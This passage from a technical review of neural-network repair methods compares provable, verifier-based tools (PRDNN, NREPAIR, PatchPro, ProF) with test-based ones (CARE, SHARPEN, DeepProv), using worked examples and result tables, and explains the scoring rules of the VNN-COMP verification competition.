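The last layer is easy to repair because y is linear in w1 and w2, but earlier layers are harder. Suppose a tool may change the weight a in h1 = ReLU(a·x1 + x2), which starts at 1. At the input (0.5, −0.4), the sum is 0.5a − 0.4, so reducing the weight lowers h1 until a = 0.8, where the unit switches off and further reductions have no effect. Changing the weight also moves the line in the input square where the unit switches on. A repair tool must account for all such switches at once, and Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) note in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* that provable repair of even a single layer is NP-hard.

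Their tool, PRDNN, avoids the problem by keeping two copies of the weights. The activation channel keeps the original weights and decides which units are on. The value channel follows those decisions and computes the output, and PRDNN changes only its weights. At (0.5, −0.4) the first unit now stays on whatever happens to a, and it passes on 0.5a − 0.4 even if that is negative. With the switches fixed, the output at any given input x is linear in the weights of any one value layer. If Δ is the list of changes to that layer, then

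new output at x = old output at x + Jₓ·Δ

where Jₓ is the table of derivatives of the outputs with respect to those weights. A requirement such as "label 7 has the highest score" is linear in the outputs, so it is linear in Δ as well. A linear program can then find the smallest Δ that meets every requirement, in polynomial time. If the program has no solution, that proves that no change to this value layer would work. PRDNN repairs one layer at a time, because changes to two layers would multiply each other.

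As a side effect of the separation, the repaired network's output can jump where two regions meet, which the original network's output did not do. If PRDNN repairs the first layer of the small network, one of the smallest solutions lowers the weight of x1 from 1 to 0.5 in both units. Near (1, 1), just above the diagonal, only the first unit is on and y is close to 1.5. Just below the diagonal, both units are on and y is close to 1. Because of these jumps, PRDNN checks a corner once for each region that meets there.

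### Points and regions

PRDNN offers two kinds of repair. Point repair corrects a finite list of inputs and works with all common activation functions, including tanh. Region repair covers infinitely many inputs but requires activation functions made of straight pieces, such as ReLU. As in the small network, changes to the value channel never move the borders between linear regions, so PRDNN can list the corners of those regions and repair them as points.

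The number of corners limits region repair. A box of 784-pixel images has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, even before any ReLU divides it further. In practice, Sotoudeh and Thakur compute the regions only along lines and across two-dimensional slices of the input space.

One test of PRDNN's point repair used SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 parameters. SqueezeNet labelled 93.6% of ordinary test images correctly, but only 18.6% of 752 photographs from a collection that misleads such networks. PRDNN could make it label all 752 correctly by changing any one of seven layers. It proved that changing either of two other layers would not work, and ran out of time on one more. Repairing the best layer took under nine minutes and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 5.3 percentage points. Fine-tuning, which means continuing ordinary training on the misleading photographs, lowered it by 13.4 or 15.4 points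 depending on the settings. The comparison favours PRDNN somewhat, since 5.3 is the best result among several layers and fine-tuning had only two tries.

One test required a network to give the correct label to every image on a line from a clean handwritten digit to the same digit in fog. Repairing the last layer with PRDNN on 100 such lines raised accuracy on a separate set of foggy digits from 19.5% to 65.5%, but lowered accuracy on clean digits by 5.9 points. Fine-tuning with good settings did better on both measures, reaching 79.5% on foggy digits and losing 3.2 points on clean ones, but with poor settings it lost 31.4 points on clean digits. Unlike PRDNN, fine-tuning gave no guarantee for the images between its samples.

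The third test used the ACAS Xu network that violates property 8. PRDNN repaired the network on ten flat slices of its five-dimensional input space in 21 seconds. The repaired network was still correct on all 5,466 previously correct inputs tested. The repair also fixed 5,176 of 5,466 counterexamples outside the slices. The proof covers only the slices, and the network still violates property 8 on the other 290 counterexamples.

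Property 8 permits either of two advisories, but a linear program cannot express "or". At each corner of a region, Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore required whichever permitted advisory had the better score in the original network. The proof works only if this choice is the same at every corner. If "clear of conflict" has the best score at one corner and "weak left" has it at another, a forbidden advisory can have the best score halfway between them.

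### Keeping the original architecture

A network repaired by PRDNN is no longer an ordinary network, because it has to run both channels. PRDNN's successor, APRNN (*Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*), keeps the original structure. According to *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Chi, Ma and colleagues, 2024), APRNN also enforces constraints at the corners of an input region, so it has the same problem with images.

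Chi and colleagues compared PRDNN and APRNN with their own method. They altered between 50 and 1,000 images until the network mislabelled them, then used those images to repair the network with each method. For PRDNN and APRNN, they tried every suitable layer and kept the best result. The table gives the loss of accuracy on ordinary test images in percentage points. The second column gives the largest permitted change to a pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

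| Network | Change | Images repaired | PRDNN | APRNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected, MNIST | 0.05 | 50 | 30.9 | 19.7 |
| Large fully connected, MNIST | 0.05 | 1,000 | 1.9 | 28.0 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 0.3 | 1,000 | 56.5 | 2.2 |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 200 | 50.2 | 61.9 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 200 | 12.2 | 7.6 |

Neither tool is consistently better, and a minimal change to the weights can still greatly reduce a network's accuracy. With 1,000 images, APRNN lowered VGG19's accuracy from 93.4% to 11.3%, close to random guessing among ten classes. On the smallest MNIST network, APRNN failed to repair any image in 10 of 15 tests.

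The repairs also did little for neighbouring images. Chi and colleagues attacked the repaired networks again, within the same distance of the original images. On MNIST, at most 2.5% of the images withstood the new attack after repair by PRDNN, and at most 12% after repair by APRNN. On CIFAR-10, none did. Both tools had corrected the listed images as individual points, so their proofs did not cover nearby images.

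### Verify, split, adjust, verify again

NREPAIR protects correct behaviour in another way. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly*, built it on the analyser ERAN and its bound-propagation method DeepPoly. It keeps the original network wherever the verifier can prove the property and uses altered copies elsewhere:

1. Run the verifier on the whole input region. If it proves the property, stop.
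2. Otherwise cut the region in two and treat each half in the same way.
3. When a part cannot be cut further, find a counterexample in it.
4. Compute which hidden unit has the most influence on the violation, and fix that unit's output at a slightly better constant value.
5. Verify the altered copy on that part. If the proof fails, adjust again, changing at most 5% of the units.
6. Join the copies with gates that send each input to the copy for its part of the region.

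In the small network, if the square is cut at x1 = 0, linear bounds prove that y is at most 4/3 on the left half. The proof fails on the right half, where (1, 0) is a counterexample with h1 = h2 = 1. If NREPAIR fixes both units at 0.7 there, y is 1.4 throughout the right half and the proof succeeds. The left half keeps its original behaviour, but y now jumps from 0 to 1.4 at the centre of the square. Larger networks lose much less of their original behaviour, because NREPAIR fixed only about three of the 300 units in an ACAS Xu network.

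Dong and colleagues ran NREPAIR on 36 ACAS Xu tasks, 34 of them about property 2, and on 551 local robustness tasks for images. They report success rates of 98.46% for ACAS Xu, 94.77% for MNIST and 96.67% for CIFAR-10. The ACAS Xu figure is the average share of input parts that NREPAIR repaired. In four of the 36 tasks, at least one part remained unrepaired, so the property holds in full for 32 tasks, or 89%. Dong and colleagues suggest raising an alarm when an input falls inside an unrepaired part.

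Fidelity on ACAS Xu was measured as the percentage of inputs that kept their label after repair, counting only inputs in the property's region that the original network had handled acceptably. It averaged 97.51% and ranged from 91.67% to 99.97%.

The gates are essential. Dong and colleagues also took the copy repaired for one image's neighbourhood and ran it on the whole test set. The last column gives its accuracy as a share of the original network's.

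| Network | Tasks | Success | Units changed (average) | Relative accuracy without gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 hidden layers | 100 | 100% | 2.92 | 98.69% |
| MNIST, 5 hidden layers | 100 | 100% | 4.34 | 95.46% |
| MNIST, 7 hidden layers | 51 | 84.31% | 13.86 | 65.52% |
| CIFAR-10, 3 hidden layers | 100 | 95% | 4.77 | 84.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 5 hidden layers | 100 | 98% | 5.71 | 75.39% |
| CIFAR-10, 7 hidden layers | 100 | 97% | 10.92 | 60.42% |

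The gates make the network bigger because each repaired part adds its own copy. The assembled ACAS Xu networks were 2 to 20 times their original size. Repair took about six minutes on average for ACAS Xu and under three for the image networks. Verification took up 99.98% of the repair time on ACAS Xu, 98.01% on MNIST and 88.22% on CIFAR-10, so a faster verifier would speed up repair almost in proportion.

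### Retraining on exact unsafe regions

NeVer 2.0 retrains a network on individual counterexamples. *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2021) instead computes the whole set of inputs that break the property. Like the exact star method, it splits the region at each ReLU that can switch, but it saves time by using an approximate check to discard pieces that are already safe.

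For the small network and the limit of 1.5, the largest unsafe piece has its corners at (0.75, 0.75), (0.75, −0.75), (1, −1) and (1, 1). The method adds such corners to the training data, each with the nearest safe output, here a value just under 1.5. It then retrains the network and computes the unsafe set again, repeating these steps until the set is empty and accuracy is above a chosen threshold. The empty set proves that the network is safe, but the loop is not guaranteed to end.

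Yang and colleagues trained 45 networks for HorizontalCAS, a collision-avoidance system related to ACAS Xu, and found that 11 violated at least one of three safety properties. Their method repaired all 11, nine of them in under a minute and the slowest in 18 minutes. Accuracy changed by between −0.31 and +2.25 percentage points, so drawdown was negligible. The proof covers the full five-dimensional region of each property, whereas PRDNN covered only slices. It helped that the original training data were available and that each network had only 300 ReLU units, which limits the number of linear pieces.

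The second test used a network that had learned to land a simulated rocket on a barge by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). There are no training data showing the right action, so the repair starts simulated landings from the unsafe corners and penalises unsafe actions. Yang and colleagues repaired three unsafe networks five times each, and all 15 runs succeeded in 5 to 44 minutes. Average reward changed by between −16.5% and +8.8%. Removing violations of one property sometimes created violations of the other, whose input region was adjacent. The loop caught these because it checks all the properties in every round, but it cannot catch violations of properties that nobody has specified.

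### Patches

Chi and colleagues leave the original network unchanged and add small networks, called patches, to its output. An indicator switches a patch on when the input lies in that patch's region. In the small example network, a patch could subtract 0.5 from y on the right half of the square.

The repair tool PatchPro trains each patch against the verifier. For local robustness, DeepPoly computes an upper bound on how far each wrong label's score can exceed the right label's over the whole region. The training loss is the sum of the positive bounds. When it reaches zero, no wrong label can outscore the right one anywhere in the region, so training has produced a proof of robustness. If the loss stays above zero, PatchPro divides the region to get tighter bounds and continues.

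PatchPro proved its repairs in all 45 MNIST tests, in 13 seconds to 21 minutes, without any loss of accuracy. It also repaired property 2 on 35 ACAS Xu networks, in 21 seconds each on average, without changing any test labels. On the same networks, PRDNN changed 88.8% of test labels on average, and REASSURE, the method of *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021), changed 85.1%. Sotoudeh and Thakur, by contrast, measured zero drawdown, but they repaired a different property on ten slices. Such differences make drawdown figures from different papers hard to compare.

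PatchPro's accuracy comes with a large increase in network size. Each MNIST patch has 7,840 weights, and every repaired image gets its own patch, so repairing 1,000 images adds nearly 8 million weights.

For images outside all repaired regions, PatchPro applies the patches trained for the label that the original network gives. This improves robustness but does not prove it. On VGG19, 93.4% of test images reportedly withstood attack, the same share that the network labels correctly without an attack. This result depends on choosing the patches from the clean image and keeping them for all altered versions of it. A deployed system under attack would normally see only the altered image, and if the original network mislabels that image, PatchPro selects the wrong patches. Chi and colleagues propose a separate detector for such cases.

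The proofs cover only MNIST and ACAS Xu. For CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, bounding the whole network would take too much computation, so Chi and colleagues trained the patches on sampled values from a late layer. They state that these repairs have no provable guarantee.

### Fairness repair

*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) extends provable repair to individual fairness. Its tool, ProF, starts from a list of people whom a yes-or-no classifier treats unfairly. For each person, it considers every version of that person that must get the same answer under the strict or broader form of the property.

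ProF first retrains the earlier layers so that a person's versions produce similar inputs to the last layer. It then changes the last layer with a mixed-integer program. For each person, either the lowest possible score must be at least 0, so that every version gets a "yes", or the highest must be below 0, so that every version gets a "no". The program finds the solution that changes the weights least.

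The size of this change depends on the verifier's bounds, because looser bounds force the repair to reduce the weights more. Ma and colleagues first describe a version with intervals and then replace them with linear bounds. In the small network, intervals allow h1 + h2 to reach 4, so enforcing y ≤ 1.5 would take weights of, say, 0.375 each. Linear bounds limit the sum to 3, so weights of 0.5 each are enough. Exact bounds would allow weights of 0.75 each.

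Ma and colleagues report that ProF reduced unfairness by 95.93% across four data sets and by 93.16% across the whole input space, compared with 71.44% and 72.67% for the best earlier method. These figures are measurements, and the proof covers only the people on the list and their versions. The proof also does not establish which decision they get, so setting all the last layer's weights to zero would satisfy every constraint by giving everyone the same decision. The proof does not rule this out, but keeping the change small makes it unlikely, and ProF also trains on a sample of the original data to preserve accuracy.

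### What the proof depends on

A repair is only as trustworthy as the software that computes and checks it. Dong and colleagues state that NREPAIR's guarantee holds if its verifier is sound. PRDNN and ProF depend on Gurobi, which uses floating-point arithmetic and tolerates tiny violations of its constraints. Minimal repairs are especially vulnerable to such errors because they stop exactly at the limit. In the small network the repaired maximum is 1.5, so the slightest rounding error could push it over the limit. Requiring a maximum of 1.499 instead would make the repair only slightly larger.

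A second verifier could check the repaired network independently, but a proof certificate would be better still. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) reports that verifiers that produce certificates did not support abstraction, which replaces a network with a simpler one that covers all its behaviour. Verifying large networks increasingly requires this technique. The paper proposes a first method for certifying proofs that use abstraction and describes the work as preliminary.

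## Repair judged by tests

Most repair tools change some of a network's weights, run the new network on test inputs, and report how many errors remain and how much accuracy the network lost. Because they don't prove that the repair is correct, they can work on networks too large for a verifier, but their results depend on the choice of test inputs.

### How CARE works

CARE, short for causality-based repair, is an engine that Sun and colleagues wrote on top of SOCRATES in 2022. It takes these steps:

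1. Check the property. If the network satisfies it, stop.
2. Hold one hidden unit at a fixed value β, run the network on many sampled inputs, and average a measure of the fault.
3. Do the same for every hidden unit, rank the units by the result, and keep the top 10%.
4. Search for new weights for those units.
5. Check the property and the accuracy again, and report an error if accuracy has dropped by more than 3%.

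Step 2 computes E[fault | do(unit = β)], the expected fault when the tool sets the unit's value to β directly instead of using inputs that produce that value. For fairness, the fault is the difference in score between two people who differ only in the protected attribute. For a backdoor, it is the score of the attacker's label.

Suppose the small network's output were y = 2h1 + h2, and the fault were a high y. Each hidden unit averages 1/3 over the input square. Holding h1 at 1 gives an average output of 2 + 1/3, or about 2.33, while holding h2 at 1 gives 2/3 + 1, or about 1.67. CARE would therefore adjust h1 before h2.

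The search in step 4 uses particle swarm optimisation, in which 20 candidate sets of weights move through the space of possible weights. If x is a candidate and v its current step, each round computes

v ← 0.8v + r₁(p − x) + r₂(g − x), then x ← x + v

Here p is the best position this candidate has found, g is the best that any candidate has found, and r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 0.41. All candidates start at the original weights with v = 0. Every term would then be zero and no candidate would ever move, so the program presumably adds some random variation.

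"Best" means the lowest value of

(1 − α) × fault + α × (1 − accuracy)

If one candidate has no fault and 83% accuracy, and another has a 5% fault rate and 87% accuracy, which one wins depends on α. With α = 0.8 they score 0.136 and 0.114, so the second wins, since the lower score is better. With α = 0.1 they score 0.017 and 0.058, so the first wins. Sun and colleagues picked α separately for each case after comparing results at different values.

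### What CARE achieved

To test fairness, they used the census, credit and bank data from their earlier work on group fairness, and again measured unfairness as the largest difference in the rate of favourable answers between any two groups.

| Data | Attribute | Unfairness before | Unfairness after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | race | 0.0431 | 0.0119 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
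| Census | age | 0.0331 | 0.0230 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Census | gender | 0.0130 | 0.0070 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Credit | age | 0.0659 | 0.0005 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Credit | gender | 0.0524 | 0.0374 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bank | age | 0.0544 | 0.0028 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

The average reduction is 61.9%, compared with 45.1% for the group's earlier method. However, Sun and colleagues set a limit of 0.01, and only three of the six repairs got below it. With a limit of 0.05, which they consider realistic, three cases failed before repair and none afterwards. They again treated the input features as independent, so the figures may not hold for real applicants.

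To test CARE on backdoors, Sun and colleagues poisoned three image classifiers with a white square of 4 × 4 pixels. The attack succeeded on over 98% of images before repair and on less than 1% afterwards, and no classifier lost as much as one percentage point of accuracy. CARE worked without being given the trigger. An existing method reconstructed one from the network, and Sun and colleagues measured the attack with that reconstruction. The reconstruction may differ from the attacker's square, so the result does not directly show that the original trigger has stopped working. The search for a repair also used the test images to measure the fault, so the final score on those images is optimistic.

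The ACAS Xu experiment covered three networks, each repaired for one property. For each network, 10,000 counterexamples and 10,000 correctly handled inputs were drawn. All the correct inputs stayed correct. About 65 counterexamples remained for property 8 and about one for property 7, so the networks repaired for those properties still violate them. None remained for property 2, but 10,000 random samples without a failure show only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.03% of such inputs fail. A small region of failures could still exist, either among the old counterexamples or where the network used to be correct. Running one of the strongest current verifiers on the repaired network would probably give a definite answer.

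The ranking of units matters a great deal for backdoors. With randomly chosen units, the same search reduced attack success by 6.4% on average, compared with 99.5% for CARE's choice. For fairness, the ranking mainly affects how much accuracy is lost. Units chosen by gradient removed more of the unfairness than CARE's units did (73.6%), but accuracy fell by 17.8 points on average.

### Constraints and imitation

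*NNrepair* (Usman, Gopinath and colleagues, 2021), which is unrelated to the NREPAIR tool in the previous section, uses a constraint solver on one layer at a time. To determine what a hidden layer should do, it uses correctly classified inputs to find which units are usually on and which are usually off for each label. When the network misclassifies an input, NNrepair treats the units that depart from this pattern as possible causes. The solver then looks for small weight changes that restore the pattern on the failing inputs and keep it on a set of correctly classified ones.

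In the worked example, a unit receives 2 × 2.5 − 1.5 × 2.75 = 0.875 on a misclassified input, so it is on when the pattern requires it to be off. Changing the weight from −1.5 to −1.9 lowers the sum to −0.225 and switches the unit off.

The solver guarantees the pattern only on the inputs in its constraints, and the pattern is only a regularity in the data. NNrepair also makes a separate repaired network for each label and then has to combine them, for instance by voting, so the result needs testing. On a digit classifier with a backdoor, accuracy on poisoned images rose from 10.38% to 55.94%, while accuracy on clean images fell by 3.11 points. On CIFAR-10 the corresponding gain was 3.77 points, and ordinary accuracy never rose by more than 0.20 points. These figures come from the combination method that did best on the test images, so a user who has to choose a method beforehand should expect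 somewhat smaller gains. When Sun and colleagues ran CARE on two of NNrepair's test networks, it reduced attack success by 99.9%, compared with 19.3% for NNrepair.

*Repairing Deep Neural Networks Based on Behavior Imitation* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents two versions of BIRDNN, which uses a network's correct behaviour as a model for repairing it. One retrains the network, giving each failing input the average of the nearest correct outputs as its new target. The other finds the units whose values differ most between failing and correct inputs and, like CARE, adjusts them by particle swarm optimisation. On the three ACAS Xu networks from CARE's tests, the second version chose its units in less than 0.1 seconds, while CARE took 36 to 41 seconds. The whole repair took about 17 seconds, compared with 198 to 370 for CARE, and no sampled counterexample remained.

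The retraining version reached 100% accuracy on 5,000 test inputs in 1 to 175 seconds. Veritex, which uses the exact unsafe regions described in the previous section, needed between 5 seconds and more than three hours. But Veritex finishes with a proof. Liang and colleagues call their own guarantee "probably approximated correct". If a share q of inputs was correct before the repair, a share v of those now fails, and a share u of the failing inputs is now correct, then a random input is correct with probability

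q(1 − v) + (1 − q)u

With q = 0.9, v = 0.001 and u = 0.95, this comes to 99.4%. As with NNV's probabilistic mode, rare failures are still possible.

### AIREPAIR and the missing control

Such tools are hard to compare because they use incompatible formats, the same problem that DNNV addressed for verifiers. *AIREPAIR* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes a platform for comparing them. The platform converts a trained network into the format each repair tool needs, sets up a separate software environment for the tool, runs the repair, and measures the network before and after. It gives the user the repaired network, the logs and the settings.

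The paper covers five tools. Apricot trains copies of the network on parts of the training data and moves the original weights towards the copies that classify a failing input correctly. DeepRepair retrains the network on images restyled to resemble the failures, and DL2 trains with logical constraints. DeepState and RNNRepair handle recurrent networks. The first three ran on eight image classifiers and the other two on three recurrent networks, 11 models in total. The data sets were MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and its 100-class version, CIFAR-100. The table gives changes in accuracy in percentage points.

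| Network and data | Accuracy before | Apricot | DeepRepair | DL2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 92.05% | −2.65 | +0.50 | −2.16 |
| ResNet34, CIFAR-10 | 91.34% | −0.38 | −1.27 | +0.23 |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 94.42% | −3.40 | −4.14 | −1.95 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 46.84% | +9.02 | +10.91 | +0.87 |
| ResNet34, CIFAR-100 | 44.16% | +13.74 | +21.42 | +1.17 |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-100 | 47.36% | +11.15 | +20.32 | −1.16 |
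| MNIST classifier | 99.45% | +0.06 | +0.17 | +0.08 |
| Fashion-MNIST classifier | 92.20% | +0.61 | +0.47 | +0.28 |

Much of the large improvement on CIFAR-100 probably came from further training. Both Apricot and DeepRepair involve more training, and the networks started at 44% to 47%, well below the 70% that ResNets usually exceed comfortably on this data set. Song and colleagues report no control in which the same networks simply train for longer, so it is unclear how much of the 21 points came from the repair method. On CIFAR-10, where the networks started above 91%, the same two tools lowered accuracy in five of six cases. Song and colleagues conclude that weaker networks are easier to repair, which fits the figures as well as the further-training explanation does.

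The platform's second measure, constraint accuracy, is the share of outputs that give certain groups of classes either a very high or a very low probability. DL2 raised it by 5.4 to 9.6 points on CIFAR-10. The printed gains for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST cannot be right, because they add 2.55 and 6.27 points to baselines of 99.96% and 100%. On the recurrent networks, DeepState raised accuracy by at most 0.19 points and RNNRepair lowered it by up to 0.33 points.

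Song and colleagues recommend first trying to change the network's weights directly, partly because, they say, this needs no training data. But Apricot, their example of this approach, needs the training data to train its copies of the network.

### Sixteen methods under the same conditions

*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough comparison so far. It examines two reasons that practitioners gave in an earlier interview study for not using repair tools. Each tool had been tested on its own data and setup, sometimes with test data used for the repair itself, and practitioners feared that fixing errors would damage something else. You, Mo and colleagues found 36 methods, excluded one as too old, and dropped 19 more that they could not reproduce or adapt. PRDNN and APRNN are not among the remaining 16.

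All 16 faced the same five image classifiers, which range from 8 to 249 layers:

- LeNet5 on MNIST digits, 97.90% accurate
- FaceNet on UTKFace, a set of face photographs, 90.33%
- VGG16 on CIFAR-10, 86.22%
- ResNet18 on CIFAR-10S, a version of CIFAR-10 that mixes colour and grey images, 65.54%
- DenseNet121 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, 71.70%

For each method, You and colleagues repaired the network with one set of images, picked the best version on a second set, and computed the final scores on a third. They ran everything three times.

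Evaluations of repair tools measured accuracy, the share of former errors that the repair fixed, the success rate of adversarial attacks, the difference in error rates between groups, and the share of test images that the network classified correctly before the repair but not after. On MNIST, the original network misclassified 105 of 5,000 test images. Apricot fixed over 70% of these errors, or roughly 75, and caused new errors on 0.39% of all test images, or about 20. The net gain is about 55 images, or 1.1% of the test set, which is close to the reported accuracy gain of 1.18%.

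| What the method changes | Accuracy | Errors fixed | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network (6 methods) | +0.17% | 14.82% | 1.94% |
| Particular layers (2 methods) | −0.50% | 5.99% | 0.94% |
| Selected units (8 methods) | −1.01% | 7.32% | 1.72% |

The last two columns have different denominators. On a network with 90% accuracy, fixing 14.82% of the errors corrects 1.48% of the images, fewer than the 1.94% that newly fail. The averages also leave out the 17 of 80 combinations of method and network that gave no usable result. In five of these, the method lowered accuracy by more than 10%. All five involved methods that change the whole network, so leaving them out makes the average for that group look better than it would with every attempt included.

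The next table gives the full ranking. The letter a marks the best group, and methods that share a letter do not differ significantly. "Completed" is the number of networks, out of five, on which the method gave a usable result.

| Method | Approach | Completed | Accuracy | Errors fixed | Robustness | Fairness | New errors | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apricot | copies trained on parts of the data | 4 | ab | a | a | a | ef | g |
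| Editable Training | retraining that makes later edits easier | 2 | b | a | a | e | g | g |
| FSGMix | extra images modelled on failures | 5 | ab | c | c | g | cd | cd |
| DeepRepair | images restyled to resemble failures | 5 | ab | c | c | a | d | e |
| HUDD | retraining on typical failures | 5 | a | a | g | a | e | e |
| HybridRepair | new labels where data are sparse | 4 | c | b | e | b | dfg | d |
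| 3M-DNN | smallest change, found with a verifier | 4 | cef | c | bc | g | d | a |
| REASSURE | patch networks | 2 | g | d | ef | – | c | a |
| Arachne | evolutionary search | 5 | e | c | f | f | d | c |
| CARE | interventions and particle swarm | 5 | f | c | b | b | d | de |
| NeuRecover | comparison with earlier training stages | 3 | f | c | b | d | e | e |
| I-REPAIR | gradient steps on selected weights | 5 | gh | b | b | f | g | c |
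| DISTRREP | riskiest errors first | 3 | h | e | c | c | f | d |
| GenMuNN | genetic algorithm | 5 | c | f | e | f | a | f |
| VERE | units chosen with a verifier's bounds | 1 | d | g | d | – | b | b |
| INNER | alignment of internal features | 5 | gh | b | bce | a | g | c |

No method is in the top group in every comparison. Apricot comes closest, but it took 227 hours on CIFAR-10 and ruined the ImageNet network. HUDD fixed many errors and raised accuracy, yet it made every network easier to attack. INNER did best on fairness, but attacks on its repaired MNIST network succeeded on 99.7% of test images. GenMuNN fixed nothing on four of the five networks, so it caused almost no new errors.

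CARE ranks in the middle in most columns, although Sun and colleagues designed it for fairness, backdoors and safety, and this study tests it on ordinary misclassification. It took 65 hours on the ImageNet network, where search methods of its kind fixed at most about 0.3% of errors. You and colleagues found the same decline with size in other methods, including Apricot, which fixed only 2.62% of errors on ResNet18.

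Only 11 of the 63 completed combinations fixed more than 5% of the errors without lowering accuracy, and ten of those used methods that change the whole network. Conservative methods introduced fewer new errors but also fixed fewer existing ones. In the paper's example, Editable Training fixed 36.49% of errors and introduced 12.39% new ones.

Some of the fairness changes are large as percentages but small in absolute terms. On the face data, 3M-DNN increased the difference between groups by 44%, from about 0.020 to 0.029. You et al. advise against DISTRREP for tasks like this one, although they never ran it on the face data. Their results are a reason to avoid 3M-DNN instead.

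They suggest reducing side effects by running the old and repaired networks together, for example by averaging their confidence in each label. In the case they show in detail, Apricot on the face data, this reduced unfairness, new errors and successful attacks while accuracy stayed fairly high. The user has to keep and run both networks.

### Shapley values and repair at run time

SHARPEN, described in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026), follows the same plan as CARE but ranks the units by Shapley values, an idea from cooperative game theory. A unit's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the output, taken over every order in which the units could join. If either of two units alone produces 1 and both together produce 4, each adds 1 when it joins first and 3 when it joins second, so each has a Shapley value of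 2. The exact calculation takes far too long for a real network, so SHARPEN uses an approximation that needs only one backward pass. It then adjusts the selected units with CMA-ES, a random search that learns which weights should change together.

SHARPEN reduced backdoor success by 98.73% on average on VGG13 and by 99.97% on ResNet18. It did less well on the larger VGG16, where one of three triggers still worked about 13% of the time and removing another lowered accuracy by 11.3%. SHARPEN took 181 seconds on VGG16, while CARE took almost 40,000 seconds and reduced attack success by less than 2%.

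But SHARPEN finds the units to repair by comparing the poisoned network with the clean one from before the attack, and anyone who still has the clean network could use it instead of repairing the poisoned one. The results on adversarial examples, reductions of 95.00% and 99.80%, also come from an easy test, because the test examples were ones that had fooled the network before repair. The previous section showed how badly some repaired networks do against new attacks.

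*DeepProv* (Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues, 2025) corrects a network while it runs, without changing its weights. It records which units are active, and how strongly, on normal inputs and on attacks. A second network learns to tell the two kinds of record apart, which helps to identify the units that matter. DeepProv then sets to zero the units that are active only under attack, and moves other suspicious units to values typical of normal inputs.

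DeepProv raised a digit classifier's accuracy under FGSM, a simple one-step attack, from 5.89% to 73.1%, and lowered its accuracy on normal images by only 0.6 points. Under a different attack, Square, the same repair raised accuracy only from 38.43% to 40.51%. Across all models, correcting a single layer raised accuracy under attack by about 55% on average. On ResNet18, DeepProv needs a separate detector to decide when to intervene, and accuracy on normal images still fell by 1.9 to 3.5 points. An attacker who knew about the corrections could search for inputs that fool the corrected network, which would be a harder test. Ben Hmida and colleagues also found that network activity differs between demographic groups, and between training images and new ones, but they only suggest that repairs for fairness and privacy may be possible.

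### Language models

None of these experiments repairs a language model. The nearest equivalent for language models is model editing, which changes a model's answer about one fact, such as who holds an office, and is meant to leave its other answers unchanged. Toolkits such as EasyEdit offer several editing methods through a common interface, much as AIREPAIR does for image classifiers. Checking only the edited sentence is a weak test, because a useful edit must also work when the question is rephrased and carry over to facts that depend on the edited one.

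Editable Training applies a similar idea to classifiers. In the comparison by You and colleagues, it gave usable results on only two of the five networks, after 78 hours on one and 323 hours on the other. These researchers list language models and agents among the systems that most need better repair methods. SHARPEN's developers hope to extend it to language models, but the computation needed to estimate Shapley values is still an obstacle for models of that size.

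## What the competitions measured

When developers test their own tools, they also choose the networks, the time limits and the competing tools. Since 2020, the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers under common rules. A second competition, ARCH-COMP, covers networks that control physical systems.

### Rules and scoring

Every VNN-COMP entrant receives the same networks as ONNX files and the same properties as VNN-LIB files. The organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost, with or without a GPU. In 2026 only three of the 13 tools ran without a GPU, and they finished ninth, eleventh and twelfth.

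Whoever proposes a benchmark sets the time limit for each instance. The limit is 20 seconds for the text benchmark safeNLP, for example, and 480 seconds for a traffic-sign benchmark. The organisers measure how long each tool takes to start up and adjust its time limits accordingly.

A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points. A wrong answer loses 150 points, and a timeout, a crash or "unknown" earns nothing. Since 2025 there has been no bonus for speed. On each benchmark, the tool with the most points gets a score of 100, the others get scores in proportion to their points, and a negative total counts as zero. A tool's final score is the sum of its benchmark scores.

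For example, on the 60 instances of SoundnessBench in 2026, α,β-CROWN answered 59 correctly and one wrongly, which gave it 59 × 10 − 150 = 440 points. Vibecheck answered 53 correctly and left seven unanswered, for 530 points. Vibecheck therefore scored 100 and α,β-CROWN scored 83.0 (440/530 as a percentage), although α,β-CROWN solved six more instances. If α,β-CROWN had left the instance it got wrong unanswered, it would have scored 100 and Vibecheck 89.8.

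With these penalties, guessing raises a tool's expected score only if the guess is right more than 15 times in 16. Some guesses are that accurate. SobolBox, the falsifier that also answers "proved" without a proof, earned points for 115 such answers on ACAS Xu, because no other tool found a counterexample to any of them.

Scaling each benchmark to 100 points stops those with many instances from deciding the result, but it gives individual instances very different weights. The cersyve benchmark, on safety certificates for controllers, has 12 instances, so each is worth up to 8.3 points. SafeNLP has 1,080 instances, each worth less than 0.1 points.

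The entrants vote on which benchmarks count. Benchmarks with votes from at least half of the entrants form the regular track. Any others with at least one vote form the extended track, which has its own ranking.

### The 2026 results

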